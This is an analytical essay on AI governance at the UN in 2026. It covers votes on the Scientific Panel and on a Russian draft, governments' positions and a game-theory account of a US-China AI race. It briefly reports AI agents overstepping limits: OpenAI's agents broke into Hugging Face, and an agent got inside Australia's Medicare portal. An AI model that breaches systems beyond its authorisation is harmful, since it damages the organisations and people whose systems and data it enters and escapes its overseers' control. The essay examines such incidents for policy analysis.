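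By February the United States had changed its approach. When the Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts, which would normally have taken a few minutes, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

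The United States also complained that the selection had been opaque. Guterres replied that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom three UN bodies had reviewed independently, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. This only partly answers the complaint, because even after a careful review, outsiders may still not know why one candidate was chosen over another. Britain supported the Panel but urged its members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

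Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia abstained, and so did Ukraine, which supported the Panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Otherwise America's allies voted in favour alongside Russia and China. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, and Mexico both regretted that there had been a vote at all. (The total was 121, so 72 members did not take part, and the 117 votes in favour come to about three fifths of the membership.)

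The United States could not stop the Panel with its vote, but the defeat had little effect on it because the Panel cannot oblige American companies to do anything. The vote did put on record that the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, rejected the body meant to assess them.

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Panel was appointed less than five months before the Geneva session of 6 and 7 July 2026, and that month it published only its preliminary report, which estimated how fast agents are improving. Less than a week after the session closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the Panel had a current case to examine. Its later findings on the breach were much sharper than a review of published research would normally be. Such a body can evidently work fast, but the Panel still had to rely on what OpenAI and outside investigators chose to release.

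Guterres had promised that the Panel would be a "crucial bridge between cutting-edge AI research and policymaking", but the policymaking side was weak in Geneva. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, and its written outcome was their summary, which no government had negotiated or voted on. A summary of this kind lets delegations speak freely, because they don't have to defend each line of it later. But it also lets them pick out the passages they like and ignore the rest, and by the autumn several governments were accusing Russia of doing this.

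### What the Russian draft contains

On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft whose title describes it as support for the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Much of the 13-paragraph text endorses what already exists. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, its stated purpose is to take stock of the two bodies' first yearly cycle "in an intergovernmental format" and confirm that member states support them.

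The draft also affirms a central coordinating role for the UN in global discussion of AI. Other provisions cover technology transfer to developing countries, cultural and linguistic diversity, the digital divide, and "digital sovereignty", the idea that a state should control the technology and data it depends on. Russia's UN mission claims that no earlier text with majority support had combined all these points.

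According to CNews, the draft says that human rights and fundamental freedoms must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which is almost word for word the wording of the American resolution of 2024. Including it required no concession from Russia and made it harder for Western governments to object on human rights grounds.

The draft's new element is a passage stressing the importance of not letting a handful of companies and states monopolize AI. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the countries that voted for the draft wanted to build their digital future without dictation from a few states and corporations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, had used similar language in the Security Council in September, accusing certain major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". But the draft contains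 no mechanism for breaking up a monopoly. Even if every state followed the text to the letter, a company could withhold its best model from every developing country without breaching it.

*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, lists the exclusion of military applications as one of the draft's main features. The earlier texts also excluded them, and the exclusion spares Russia any discussion of its own weapons. It may also help the draft pass. Plenary recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and 79 votes to 57 is only 58%, but a text about development needs only a simple majority.

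### Who voted which way

Nakanune, a Russian news site citing the state agency TASS, reports that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the 79 countries in favour. The European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay opposed it. Most of the opponents were Western governments, though Paraguay belongs to the Group of 77.

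Russia's description of the result as a victory for the developing world is too generous. The Group of 77 has 134 members, but it supplied at most 76 of the 79 votes in favour, because three of the supporters, Russia, Belarus and Mexico, do not belong to it. More than 50 of its members therefore abstained, voted no or stayed away, although the text was supposed to be written for them. In 2024, China's resolution on much the same subject had attracted more than 140 co-sponsors before anyone asked for a vote.

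The number of abstentions is in doubt. The Russian reports all give 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and credits the UN's press release on the meeting. There is something to be said for each figure. With 47, the number of delegations taking part comes to 183, which is close to the 184 and 183 that voted on two other drafts at the meeting, whereas 42 gives 178. On the other hand, EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for that day's draft on international trade, so one number may have slipped into the wrong place. The trade figure at least looks right, since the committee's trade text of 2024 drew 47 abstentions as well, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. The outcome is the same either way. (EconoTimes also dates the vote to 25 November, but Sputnik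 had reported it when it was still the evening of the 24th in New York.)

### The reasons governments gave

Most opponents raised procedural objections. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had taken place. The commitment was most likely the sequence agreed in 2025, in which governments negotiate common priorities around the second Dialogue before taking them to the review of the Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

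This complaint is more serious than it sounds, because delegations in UN negotiations like to start from "agreed language", meaning phrases that the Assembly has already adopted. If the Assembly endorses digital sovereignty and a warning about monopolies in December 2026, Russia can present both as settled in 2027, and the Europeans will have to argue for removing them. A government can dislike that prospect even if it has no objection to the phrases themselves.

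Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate process. It also had a fair argument, which it did not press very hard, at least in the published accounts. The Assembly set up both bodies, so it would not be odd for it to review their first year. Nothing else in the plan would have given governments a text of their own until 2027, rather than two co-chairs' summary of a meeting where companies also spoke.

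The United States objected to the substance of the draft, saying that it favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating all of them equally. That probably refers to open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify. RAPSI reports that during the talks other delegations had complained about the parallel negotiations, the selective quotation from the Geneva summary and too much attention to open-source technology. Russia says that it then removed the most contentious provisions and included proposals from several regional groups, but the Americans evidently still found enough to object to. Leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, which gives the US government a commercial reason to resist as well as a principled one.

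Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. This argument is circular, because Britain's own vote contributed to the lack of consensus. It makes more sense as a view about the two bodies, which have no powers and so depend on nearly everyone's goodwill.

Mexico voted in favour of the draft but asked for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue, a concern close to the EU's complaint. Zambia abstained because there was no secured funding for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. For a government in Zambia's position, the cost of sending experts to New York in May 2027 may matter more than any wording about monopolies, and a resolution of principles does not fund their travel. Cuba gave the fullest case for the draft, arguing that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making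 AI, using it and setting its rules.

Chumakov dismissed the procedural explanations as "pretexts" for delay. He said the opponents really objected to including aid to poorer countries and concern about concentrated power in a UN text. He added that Russia had not meant to split the consensus on AI.

### How the consensus broke

Part of the change comes from the United States' refusal, on principle, to let texts pass without a vote, whether or not they concern AI. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted 39 resolutions from the Second Committee and needed a recorded vote on only eight, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*. At its November 2026 meeting, the committee voted on 12 of 13 texts, including one on sand and dust storms that passed by 179 votes to 3. This comparison is rough because it sets a whole session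 against one meeting, but the pattern had already appeared in November 2025, when even a text on consumer product safety went to a vote and passed by 171 to 2. Any AI resolution would probably have faced a recorded vote in 2026.

That explains why there was a vote, but not why 57 states opposed the draft. At the committee's 2025 session, only Argentina and the United States voted against its text on digital technology for development, and only Israel abstained, according to the United Nations voting list. In February 2026 the Europeans backed the Scientific Panel against American objections. Nine months later they joined the United States in voting against the draft, whose stated aim was to support the Panel. Ireland opposed the draft on behalf of the EU, whose members include Spain, which helped design the Panel, and Estonia, which co-chaired the Dialogue.

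The opposition of 57 consisted of two camps that wanted nearly opposite things. The United States regards the Panel and the Dialogue as overreach and would be content to see them wither. The EU wants them to succeed and thought that a rival text would upset the timetable. The vote therefore does not show that Europe has adopted the American view.

It is harder to say whether the EU also disliked the substance. European governments worry about depending on a few American companies, and several speak of their own "digital sovereignty", but they have usually insisted that companies transfer technology only voluntarily and on agreed terms. China's 2024 text asked for help for developing countries without provoking these objections. However, it did not warn about monopolies, and it came before there was a timetable to disrupt, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause.

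No government is reported to have given Russia's authorship as its reason. It probably played some part, since Russia was four years into its full-scale war in Ukraine and North Korea was a co-sponsor. But the pattern is older than the war. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian proposal to draft a treaty against cybercrime, almost the same result as in November 2026. Western states said then too that Russia was setting up a rival to an existing process, in that case a European treaty they preferred. They joined the talks anyway, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the resulting convention without a vote.

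The cybercrime proposal set up a negotiating committee with a task and a deadline, whereas the AI draft mostly endorses bodies that already exist. Still, the cybercrime case suggests that a narrow vote can lead to further action, and that governments which vote no may take part in it.

The cybercrime text also gives some idea of how support for the AI draft might change between the committee and the plenary. It passed by 88 to 58 in committee and by 79 to 60 in the plenary. If the AI draft lost as many supporters and gained as many opponents, it would still pass, by 70 to 59. The plenary was due to take up the draft in December, when the Assembly normally considers all of the Second Committee's reports together.

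## What does each government want?

Governments that want different things can vote the same way, as the European Union and the United States did on the Russian draft in November 2026. Their speeches show their differences more clearly. Most of the influential governments set out their positions in New York over three days in September. Twenty-two leaders published a joint call on the 21st for control of the most powerful models. The General Assembly's annual debate of world leaders opened on the 22nd, and the Security Council discussed AI on the 23rd.

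### The Security Council, 23 September

UNN reports that France, which chaired the Council that month, called the meeting because it thought the UN had paid too little attention to AI as a threat to peace. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke and disagreed about what the main danger was.

Amodei, of Anthropic, said the misuse of AI models and developers' loss of control over them were risks grave enough for the Council. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company. He suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common standards for testing models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global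 safety rules* (2026) adds that he asked for international reporting of serious incidents. The weapons ban should be easy to agree on, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method. The convention has no inspectors, though, so a new agreement would be useful mainly if it added checks, or duties for AI companies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments answerable to the public should help shape them. He also warned his industry not to accept too much risk just because the benefits look so large.

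Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, and he was the least alarmed of the three. For him the biggest risk was the "asymmetry" of powerful AI, which can favour attackers over defenders and leaves a few companies and countries with far more power than others. He asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, and he objected to arguments that rely on fear and science-fiction imagery. His company had used AI to defend itself, he pointed out. Hugging Face distributes open models, so a remedy that spreads AI more widely suits its business. (Common testing standards would suit Anthropic and OpenAI too, since they would also bind competitors who test less.)

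The governments disagreed more about who should act on the danger than about the danger itself. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that states could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government". His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any global regulator. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and institutions and share best practices with others.

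The heads of two American companies asked for international standards, but the American government refused. Its refusal carries more weight in the Security Council than anywhere else at the UN, because it has a veto there.

### The United States: national rules and chosen partners

The day before the Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology rather than restrain it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

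One reason is the American lead, which Trump said he meant to keep. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Scientific Panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An international limit on training would therefore fall mostly on American companies. Trump also doubts the warnings, which he compared to those about climate change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, one of the summer's breaches, lay with the company's management rather than a swarm of agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. If he is right, a government can deal with the problem by supervising the companies on its own territory.

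An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the American government up to 30 days' access to a powerful AI model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences.

Abroad, the US administration works through groups it chooses. The main one is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, which had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Tanner and colleagues describe these arrangements as concerned with supply and growth. The arrangements would not have helped Australia learn any sooner that an agent was inside its Medicare portal.

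OpenAI made the best case against its own government's policy. diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius* quotes a blog post in which the company argued that the United States could either lead on global standards now or see a fragmented and conflicting system develop. The administration can reply that a country with three quarters of the computing power has little to fear from other countries' rules, and that a UN process would give its rivals a vote on rules for American companies. That reply holds as long as foreign customers have no alternative to American suppliers. But rules are already fragmenting, with the EU's AI Act in place and Australia preparing its own law.

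### China: the UN, and an organisation in Shanghai

China says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, and in 2026 it also founded its own organisation. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Indonesia and Pakistan sent senior ministers to sign. Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of President Putin's office, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

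The organisation will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Chinese state media announced, somewhat prematurely, that it had been created. States normally ratify such an agreement after signing it, and by early December there were no reports that this one had entered into force.

Xi Jinping described the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and said that AI must stay under human control. He also objected to governments that define national security too broadly or put their own security above everyone else's. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) links this objection to American export controls,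 which have restricted China's purchases of advanced chips since 2022. China therefore has a direct interest in a forum where other countries will agree that withholding technology is wrong.

If the UN is the proper centre, why does China need a separate organisation headquartered in a Chinese city? Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative structure. China's defenders can point out that the founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and that Guterres attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023, but added that no handful of countries or companies should govern AI. The organisation will not compete with anyone if it only runs training courses, but if it begins to write technical standards for its members, they will have less reason to wait for the UN's.

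China's position on restraint is less clear. Fu Cong asked the Council for stronger rules, and CNews reports that he favoured limits on AI. But Chinese officials did not say in their speeches which limits China would accept for its own companies, and China did not sign the leaders' call, whose signatories want independent evaluators to have real access to models. China may not want to accept limits before the United States does.

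### What the leaders' call of September asks for

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the call on 21 September. News agencies reported it as a demand for binding measures. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), for example, has leaders of more than 20 countries urging "binding safety measures". The text itself, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is milder. The word "binding" does not occur in it. It calls for:

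- companies to develop open safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks;
- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

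The call does not make clear who would make the testing mandatory, since it addresses that demand to the companies. It proposes exploring an institution that would call a meeting when a threshold is reached. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call sets no thresholds and creates no agency, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observes that it does not ask outright for a slowdown. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but that agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, which goes well beyond what the call requests.

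The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, as the Finnish president's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts them. (Finland supplied both its president and its prime minister.)

| Region | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, and the European Commission |
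| Elsewhere | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |

The usual description of the signatories as "mostly European" is therefore only just accurate. More importantly, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at launch, though the call remained open to them. Most of the governments asking for control have no leading AI developer of their own.

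Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks of AI cross borders. Australia, another signatory, experienced this cross-border risk in the Medicare breach.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the signatories have misidentified the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He thinks a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but the EU and the American government could enforce existing European law and laws against hacking now. He said the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his criticism.

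He has a point about the timing, and the call doesn't prevent prosecution. But laws against hacking apply after a break-in, and the signatories want someone to examine a model before it can do harm. Prosecution also depends on the state that can enforce its laws against the company. Most of the 20 countries would have to rely on the United States for that, and they are trying to escape that dependence.

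### Britain and France: leading, each in its own way

Britain wants much of what is in the call but has chosen to pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027 instead. Miliband outlined the plan to the Council in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers would test frontier models rigorously, governments would be able to see what the companies are doing, and states would strengthen their cyber defences and critical infrastructure in case these measures fail to stop a dangerous model. The aim is "a single set of global principles and standards".

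The G20 has the right members, since it includes the United States, China and the EU. But it works by consensus, so the American objection that stops a UN regulator could stop British standards too. It also leaves most developing countries without a seat of their own. Britain seems to be betting, with some basis, that Washington will accept from a friend in a small group what it rejects from the UN. Miliband said that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading companies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also announced a partnership with Washington to detect cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Standards that the companies already follow might meet less resistance than new ones, but they might also do less to change what the companies do.

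Macron's first concern is that no country become "a vassal of one of the major powers", so he has proposed a pooled open-source model. He told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and be able to audit the systems it uses. He conceded that a race to build frontier models was under way and said France intended to take part. He also wants closer international cooperation in sensitive areas such as defence, space and cybersecurity.

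These aims conflict. Once a developer has published a model, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A shared model as good as the best American ones would give every government the independence that Macron wants, but criminals could use it too. Delangue told the Council that defenders also need strong models and that secrecy mostly protects the companies that already lead. This is the best reply, and it is persuasive for models somewhat behind the frontier. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a defender with the same model cannot undo an outbreak. Macron could resolve the conflict by publishing only models that had passed the audits he calls for, though this would sometimes mean not publishing the best one.

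### Russia: against monopolies, and against rules for weapons

Russia has fewer leading AI companies to protect than the United States or China, and it is cut off from much Western technology. It would benefit from both open exchange and a UN text against domination by a few states and corporations. Its diplomats describe AI as a technology "for all" and for good, which appeals to many governments that are not especially friendly to Russia.

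On weapons, however, Russia voted against two resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Only Belarus and North Korea joined it in opposing the one on autonomous weapons, and only North Korea joined it in opposing the one on military AI. Russia consistently argues that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons, and that any talks belong in the forum of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Preferring that forum is legitimate, but the consensus rule also lets Russia block any result.

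This casts some doubt on the stated motives of the campaign against monopolies. A state that fears concentrated AI power should presumably worry most about armed AI. Russia's supporters can answer that a text on development need not cover weapons, and that the earlier texts didn't either.

### The Security Council again, 24 November

On the day a committee approved Russia's draft on civilian AI, the Security Council debated uses of AI that the draft excludes. Latvia, which held the Council presidency in November, called the open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. According to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), Latvian President Edgars Rinkēvičs, who had signed the September call, was to chair the debate, and the agenda included autonomous weapons and the use of AI in early warning,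 mediation and peacekeeping. A Microsoft executive was among the speakers.

According to the Iranian news site Javan Online (2026), Guterres told the Council that today's wars had become a testing ground for AI targeting, and that civilian deaths must never be blamed on the algorithm. He wanted only humans to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and governments to start negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons immediately. He also asked for direct lines of communication between states to keep miscalculations from becoming crises. He said the countries with the greatest AI capability bear the greatest responsibility.

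India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, agreed that human judgment must remain central and that people must answer for what weapons do. Like Russia, he wanted to deal with the matter under the 1980 convention. He also warned about terrorists using AI and about manipulated data misleading decision-makers, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). He saw civilian uses that the UN itself might welcome, such as satellite imagery and analytical tools that help it foresee a crisis or protect peacekeepers.

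In a summary of his speech that he posted and ETV Bharat reproduced, he also criticised states that deny others technology through export controls and licensing. He wrote that the countries of the Global South should not be "mere consumers" with no stake in how AI is developed and regulated.

### The Group of 77: access, skills and a vote that counts

India belongs to the Group of 77, and Harish's complaint is close to the bloc's common position. When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel in February 2026, Uruguay asked on the group's behalf for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping the rules. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries, according to the United Nations. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that developing countries run jointly,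 is more concerned with money. In its July statement to the Global Dialogue, it asked that existing commitments be carried out, with financing and measurable progress (South Centre, 2026).

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before that meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only type of contributor to put capacity-building first, while most other types put safety first. This opens the bloc to the criticism that spreading powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it also spreads the danger.

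The group argues that skills are a form of safety, because a country that cannot test a model must rely on the seller's claims about it. This is convincing for evaluators and incident teams, and low-income countries have almost no incident teams. It is less convincing for computing power, which can train a dangerous model as easily as a useful one. The Scientific Panel gives the group some support, finding that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops as well as from unequal access to it. On that view, neither China's training places nor American exports would close the gap, because the important decisions would still be made in Beijing or California.

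The bloc does not oppose regulation, and its members' views vary widely. Its members Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates all signed the September call. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, which is also a member, told the Assembly that a handful of technology companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission. Lula treats restraint and fairness as the same cause, but a government that mainly wants cheap access to American models may see them as competing.

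The group's preferred forum, the Global Dialogue, also has an uncertain future. The Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in May 2027. If the group wants an equal voice, it will first need to preserve the Dialogue, where it has one.

### Where votes and speeches part

The gap between what a government says and how it votes is clearest for the United States. In February 2026 it told the General Assembly to leave technology alone and keep to its core missions, the first of which is international peace and security. Two months earlier it had voted, along with Russia and a few others, against an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, a subject squarely within that mission. Its objection to UN rules on AI is therefore not only about the Assembly's mandate.

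China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it abstained in December 2023 when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, which only asked the Secretary-General for a report. India voted against the resolution. Its vote was more consistent with its speeches than China's was, because India has always wanted the subject kept within the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

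The European governments that signed the September call asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms, but two months later they voted against a Russian text supporting those mechanisms. They did so mostly because of procedural objections. They will still find the vote awkward to explain to the African and Asian governments they are asking to sign on to a new institution.

Some governments avoid choosing a side by joining several initiatives. Kazakhstan entered Pax Silica in June, signed the Shanghai agreement in July and endorsed the leaders' call in September. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that the Chinese-led organisation could become a leading international institution. Costa Rica, which helped to negotiate the UN's two AI bodies, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Dialogue, are also in Pax Silica. None of these texts yet requires its signatories to refuse anything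 to the other side, so governments can join all of them without giving up much. Their response to a binding agreement would be better evidence of what they want.

| Government or group | Restraint | Binding force | Forum | Technology sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects international limits; voluntary access to models before release at home | Opposes international obligations | National institutions and chosen partners | Shares best practices; restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
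| China | Favours limits, without specifying them for its own companies | Wants stronger rules; legal form left open | The UN, and its own organisation in Shanghai | Offers training; opposes export controls |
| Signatories of the September call | Testing before release; no explicit slowdown | Testing to be "mandatory", but the call itself has no legal force | A possible new institution, for UN members to explore | Expertise and trusted evaluation for every region |
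| Britain | Rigorous testing of frontier models | Common standards; legal form left open | The G20 in 2027 | Benefits for North and South, without a specific scheme |
| France | Audits and oversight, while joining the race | Market access conditional on accepting safety principles | An international framework, and its own Paris Call | A pooled open-source model |
| Russia | Opposes slowing development; votes against resolutions on military AI | Assembly recommendations for civilian AI; no new treaty on weapons | The UN; the 1980 convention for weapons | Technology transfer and no monopolies |
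| Group of 77 | Members differ; access comes first | Wants "comprehensive international frameworks" | The UN, with an equal voice | The central demand, with financing |

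## Can the United States and China slow down together?

China may not want to limit its AI developers before the United States does, and the United States has the same reason to wait for China. This is a game theory problem, because each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement between them would slow most frontier development even if no other country joined, since the two countries hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

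### When racing pays

Suppose each government can either hold back on AI development or race. If both hold back, each gets an outcome worth 3. A government that races while the other holds back gets 4 if it succeeds and 0 if the attempt ends in disaster, which happens with probability p. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, so a government gains by it only if it puts the chance of disaster below 25%.

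But the rival may race too. Say that a government that holds back while the other races gets 1 if the racer succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, because a disaster would hurt everyone. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first (worth 4) or second (worth 1), so racing is worth 2.5(1 − p). Here are one government's average payoffs at a low and a high chance of disaster:

| What happens | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
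|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Both race | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At p = 0.1, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2.25 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back is worth little, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if it expects the other to keep theirs.

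At p = 0.4, each government's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both governments expect restraint, neither has a reason to cheat, but if either expects a race, it will race too. With these payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 3(1 − p)/(1 + 5p). This threshold is 60% when p is 0.4 and only 20% when p is 0.7, so a government that is very afraid of disaster needs much less trust in its rival.

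Two racing governments could be in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and an outsider can't tell which by watching them. Good evidence that the other side is holding back would be enough to sustain an agreement in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for cheating. Repeated play can provide that penalty. At p = 0.1, a government that cheats gains 0.6 once, then loses 0.75 in every later round in which its rival races in return. But this threat won't deter a government that expects the first superintelligence to give it a permanent lead, because it won't expect any later rounds.

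The two governments may also disagree about p. If Washington thinks it is 0.1 and Beijing thinks it is 0.4, Washington will race and Beijing's best reply is to race too, so a low estimate by one government is enough to start a race. A larger prize also strengthens the incentive to race. If racing alone and succeeding were worth 10 instead of 4, racing alone would be worthwhile at any p below 0.7.

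The hardest case is a government confident of winning. If it gives itself a 90% chance of coming first, a race is worth 3.7(1 − p) to it. This is more than 3 whenever p is below about 0.19, so the government would then turn down even a perfectly enforced agreement. The American position looks close to this. The Chinese government may be optimistic too. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, describes China as close enough to believe that it can catch up.

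Neither government has published an estimate of p, but both talk as if it were low. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. When American AI executives asked for a slower pace in September, China's foreign ministry rejected the idea and warned against spreading panic, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026).

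### Cutting corners to stay ahead

The simple game treats p as given, but developers partly choose it, since they can take more care and go more slowly. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built this choice into the best-known model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. The model has these variables:

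- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Capability.** Each team draws a random level between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less on taking risks.
- **Safety (s).** Each team picks a level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then avoids disaster with probability s.
- **Enmity (e).** A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.
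- **Information.** Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

If the teams know nothing about capabilities, each one chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level, unless μ/(ne) was above 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that margin divided by e, because at any higher level the second team would do better by reducing its own safety level to overtake the leader.

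Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one example, there are two teams, and μ and e both equal 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the average chance rises to about 67%, because small leads are more common than large ones and a team with a small lead takes large risks.

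This is only a narrow argument against openness between Washington and Beijing, because the teams in the model learn about each other's ability but never about each other's safety, and they cannot make agreements. An agreement to slow down would need evidence about what each side is refraining from doing. That evidence would probably reveal some capabilities too, so negotiators have a reason to share test methods and incident reports before performance figures.

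The model also treats each competitor as a single team, but the United States has several frontier developers racing one another. A better relationship with China would reduce the enmity (e) between the two countries but leave the domestic race unchanged.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

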